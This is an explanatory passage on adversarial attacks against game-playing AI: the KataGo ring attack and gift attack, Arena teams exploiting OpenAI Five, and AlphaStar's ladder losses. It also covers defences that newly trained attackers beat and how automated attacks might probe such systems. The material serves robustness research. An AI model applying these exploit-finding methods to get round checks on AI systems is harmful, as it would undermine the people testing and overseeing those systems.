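Pelrine told reporters that learning the method was "not completely trivial, but it's not super-difficult". Other players have since used it against several more programs. The attacking program did much worse against programs it had not trained on, winning 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. A person who understood the idea could adapt to a new opponent, but the attacking program chose its moves by predicting KataGo's replies, and the other programs kept replying differently.

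### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker could not win any of 400 games against KataGo with search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of 400 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. The retrained attacker still captured a ring, but in a different part of the board.

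*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, KataGo learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker then learned to beat the new KataGo, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board. This might explain why KataGo misjudges large rings, so the researchers trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

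All results below use 65,536 visits per move, far more than KataGo needs to be superhuman. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary of the work.

| Defence | Won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions, December 2023 version | 27% |
| Practice from ring positions, May 2024 version | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% |
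| Vision transformer | 78% |

The May 2024 version was not necessarily worse than the December one, since it faced a different attacker.

Every attacker in the table used some form of ring, but another attacker found a new trick against the December 2023 version of KataGo. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stopped it from recapturing. This "gift attack" won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

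The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, one new attacker won 81% of its games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any one known attack took little computing power. In their arms race, finding the next attack took 18 times as much computing power as the defence. They think a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, but nobody has yet shown this.

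No study of Go from 2025 or 2026 appears to have found a defence that holds. Defences have failed in other games too. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that, on a small StarCraft II map, a defence called PATROL stopped working once researchers changed the density of attackers and retrained them.

### The three cases side by side

| | KataGo | OpenAI Five | AlphaStar Final |
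|---|---|---|---|
| Who found the weakness | An attacking program, then people who studied its games | A team in the Arena | Ladder players who did not know their opponent |
| Access | Unlimited games and free use of the network | Live games over about 78 hours | Anonymous ladder games |
| Number of games | About 1 million for the attacker | 7,257 for all teams together | 90 for all opponents together |
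| Repeatable | Yes, over thousands of games and by several people | Yes, ten wins in a row by one team | Not shown |
| Attacker's skill | The program plays like a novice, and Pelrine is a strong amateur | Winning players averaged 6,500 MMR | Mostly Masters and Grandmasters |
| Was the victim superhuman? | Yes, by a wide margin | It beat the world champions, in a reduced game | No |
| Did it search ahead? | Yes | No | No |
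| Repairs | Several, and new attackers beat each of them | None tested against the public | None tested against the public |

### What the cases have in common

All three systems learned mainly from opponents that resembled themselves. Large rings are rare in normal Go, so KataGo seldom met an opponent that built one on purpose. OpenAI Five probably had just as little practice against teams that split-pushed and avoided fights all game. The vision transformer also lost to the ring attack, which makes KataGo's type of network an unlikely cause of the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. But the transformer program learned by self-play too, so their experiment can't rule out a more general weakness of neural networks.

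Lack of practice can't be the whole explanation, though. By May 2024, KataGo had trained on ring positions for well over a year, and it still lost to an attacker that made the ring larger and more oblong. People find the different rings about equally easy to deal with. KataGo seems to have learned to handle the rings it had seen without learning what makes a ring dangerous.

AlphaStar's Protoss agent may have had the same problem. It could stop an ordinary cannon rush but not the enclosed cannon, though the evidence comes from only two ladder games.

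The other similarity is that none of these systems learned from losing. Pelrine could study recorded games for as long as necessary and then use the same plan 15 times against the same bot. The team that beat OpenAI Five ten times could also reuse its plan, but only for one weekend. AlphaStar's opponents couldn't do this because its ladder games were anonymous.

### Where the comparison breaks down

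The Arena winners were very good at Dota 2, so it is hard to say how much of their success came from skill and how much from the bots' weaknesses. The attacking program in Go loses to novices, so its wins almost certainly come from weaknesses in the programs it beats. There is no record of a team of beginners beating OpenAI Five by split-pushing, which would be the Dota equivalent.

AlphaStar wasn't superhuman, so strong players could beat it without an exploit. Seven of its 29 ladder defeats were conventional games against strong opponents. KataGo at 4,096 visits would almost never lose a conventional game to a person.

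Hidden information may also explain some of the exploits in StarCraft II and Dota 2. AlphaStar sometimes lost because it had not scouted, and OpenAI Five depended on a script to buy the items that reveal invisible heroes. In Go, both players see the whole board, so KataGo had all the information it needed to save the ring. The ring attack worked even though KataGo's developers had written some knowledge of Go into the program by hand, including a count of liberties.

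Hidden information also makes attacks harder. *SUB-PLAY* (2024), which studies attacks on teams of agents, notes that most earlier research assumed two players and an attacker who could see everything. In Dota 2 and StarCraft II, the human and the bot each have to guess what the other is doing.

KataGo's search makes its failure more surprising than those of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar. Those two chose actions straight from their networks, so a single network error could lead directly to a bad action. KataGo could correct such an error by looking ahead, and sometimes did. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions in which KataGo had played a losing move at 1,600 visits. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. This kind of search is much harder in the two video games, where a program would have to estimate what it can't see and choose actions several times a second.

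The Arena players found their exploit in one weekend. Professionals and enthusiasts had played and studied with KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited the ring before them. The most likely reason for the difference is that split-pushing is a normal Dota strategy, which players would try early on. The ring attack takes dozens of moves that look bad, and a player who tried the opening stages would seem to be losing badly until the very end, which is a reason for a person to give up but doesn't stop a program that plays a million games.

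The ten-win team's method is therefore the closest match to the Go attack. AlphaStar's ladder losses look similar in some details, such as the enclosed cannon, but they don't show one fixed agent losing repeatedly, which is what made the Go result convincing.

### What would an automated attack have found?

Nobody outside the two companies seems to have had enough access to attack OpenAI Five or the final AlphaStar the way Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo. KataGo's code, networks and training history are public. Arena players could only play live games on OpenAI's servers, and playing a million games would have required about 140 events the size of Arena. Neither company is known to have released its network. Recorded games would not have been enough, because an attacker has to see how the victim responds to new strategies.

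OpenAI and DeepMind could have tried training attackers against their own programs. Timbers and colleagues did something similar with a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program. Wang and colleagues report that the Timbers attacker won 90% of its Go games against AlphaZero without search and 65% when AlphaZero searched with 800 visits.

OpenAI could probably have supplied enough computing power for a similar attack. If the attack took the same 14% of the victim's training computation as in Go, it would have used about 112 petaflop/s-days, less than the 150 that OpenAI used for Rerun. An attack in Dota 2 could easily need a larger or smaller share. An untrained attacker acting at random would almost never win a game, but it could have started against early versions of OpenAI Five, as the Go attacker did with KataGo. OpenAI's shaped reward would also have given it something to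 learn from before its first win.

Such an attacker might have rediscovered the ten-win team's method and carried it out with better timing. It might also have found a tactic no human would try, like the blocker's lying on the ground. This is speculation, but the bots had trouble with ridges of rock and invisible heroes, and a program could have tested thousands of ways to use them.

OpenAI would then have had to check that the attacker was exploiting a weakness rather than simply playing better, as Rerun probably was. It could have tested the attacker against a good human team that OpenAI Five usually beats. If the attacker lost, it had probably beaten OpenAI Five by exploiting a weakness.

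AlphaStar had already faced automated attacks from the exploiters in its league, but each main exploiter trained for only about a day before it was reset. An attack on the frozen final agent could have run for much longer.

The Go experiments suggest that the length of an attacker's training matters. After around 220 million training steps, the attacker regularly beat KataGo without search but won almost no games against KataGo searching with 4,096 visits. It struggled against search until nearly 500 million of its 545 million steps. Stopping halfway would have made search look like a reliable defense. Similarly, in the arms race, three of the nine attackers did badly, which made their victims look robust. The last attacker, which trained for longer, beat all three victims.

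A longer attack would therefore probably have found weaknesses that AlphaStar's exploiters missed, and the enclosed cannon is an obvious candidate. AlphaStar might still have been harder to attack than a system trained by plain self-play. Wang and colleagues mention its league as one approach that could be more robust. But league training has limits. In the Street Fighter experiment in *Reinforcement Learning*, a trained attacker eventually beat every agent more than half the time.

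AlphaStar's ladder rating gives little idea of how well such an attack would have done. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) gives an example from the card game *Legends of Code and Magic*. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 points when researchers trained a separate opponent to beat each one. The researchers ran only one attack per defence, so the exact size of the gap may not be reliable.

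Newer methods could reduce the computation such tests need. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that an agent handles badly. It doesn't require training an attacker and works with any type of agent, but testers must still be able to run the agent, and only the companies could run OpenAI Five and AlphaStar.
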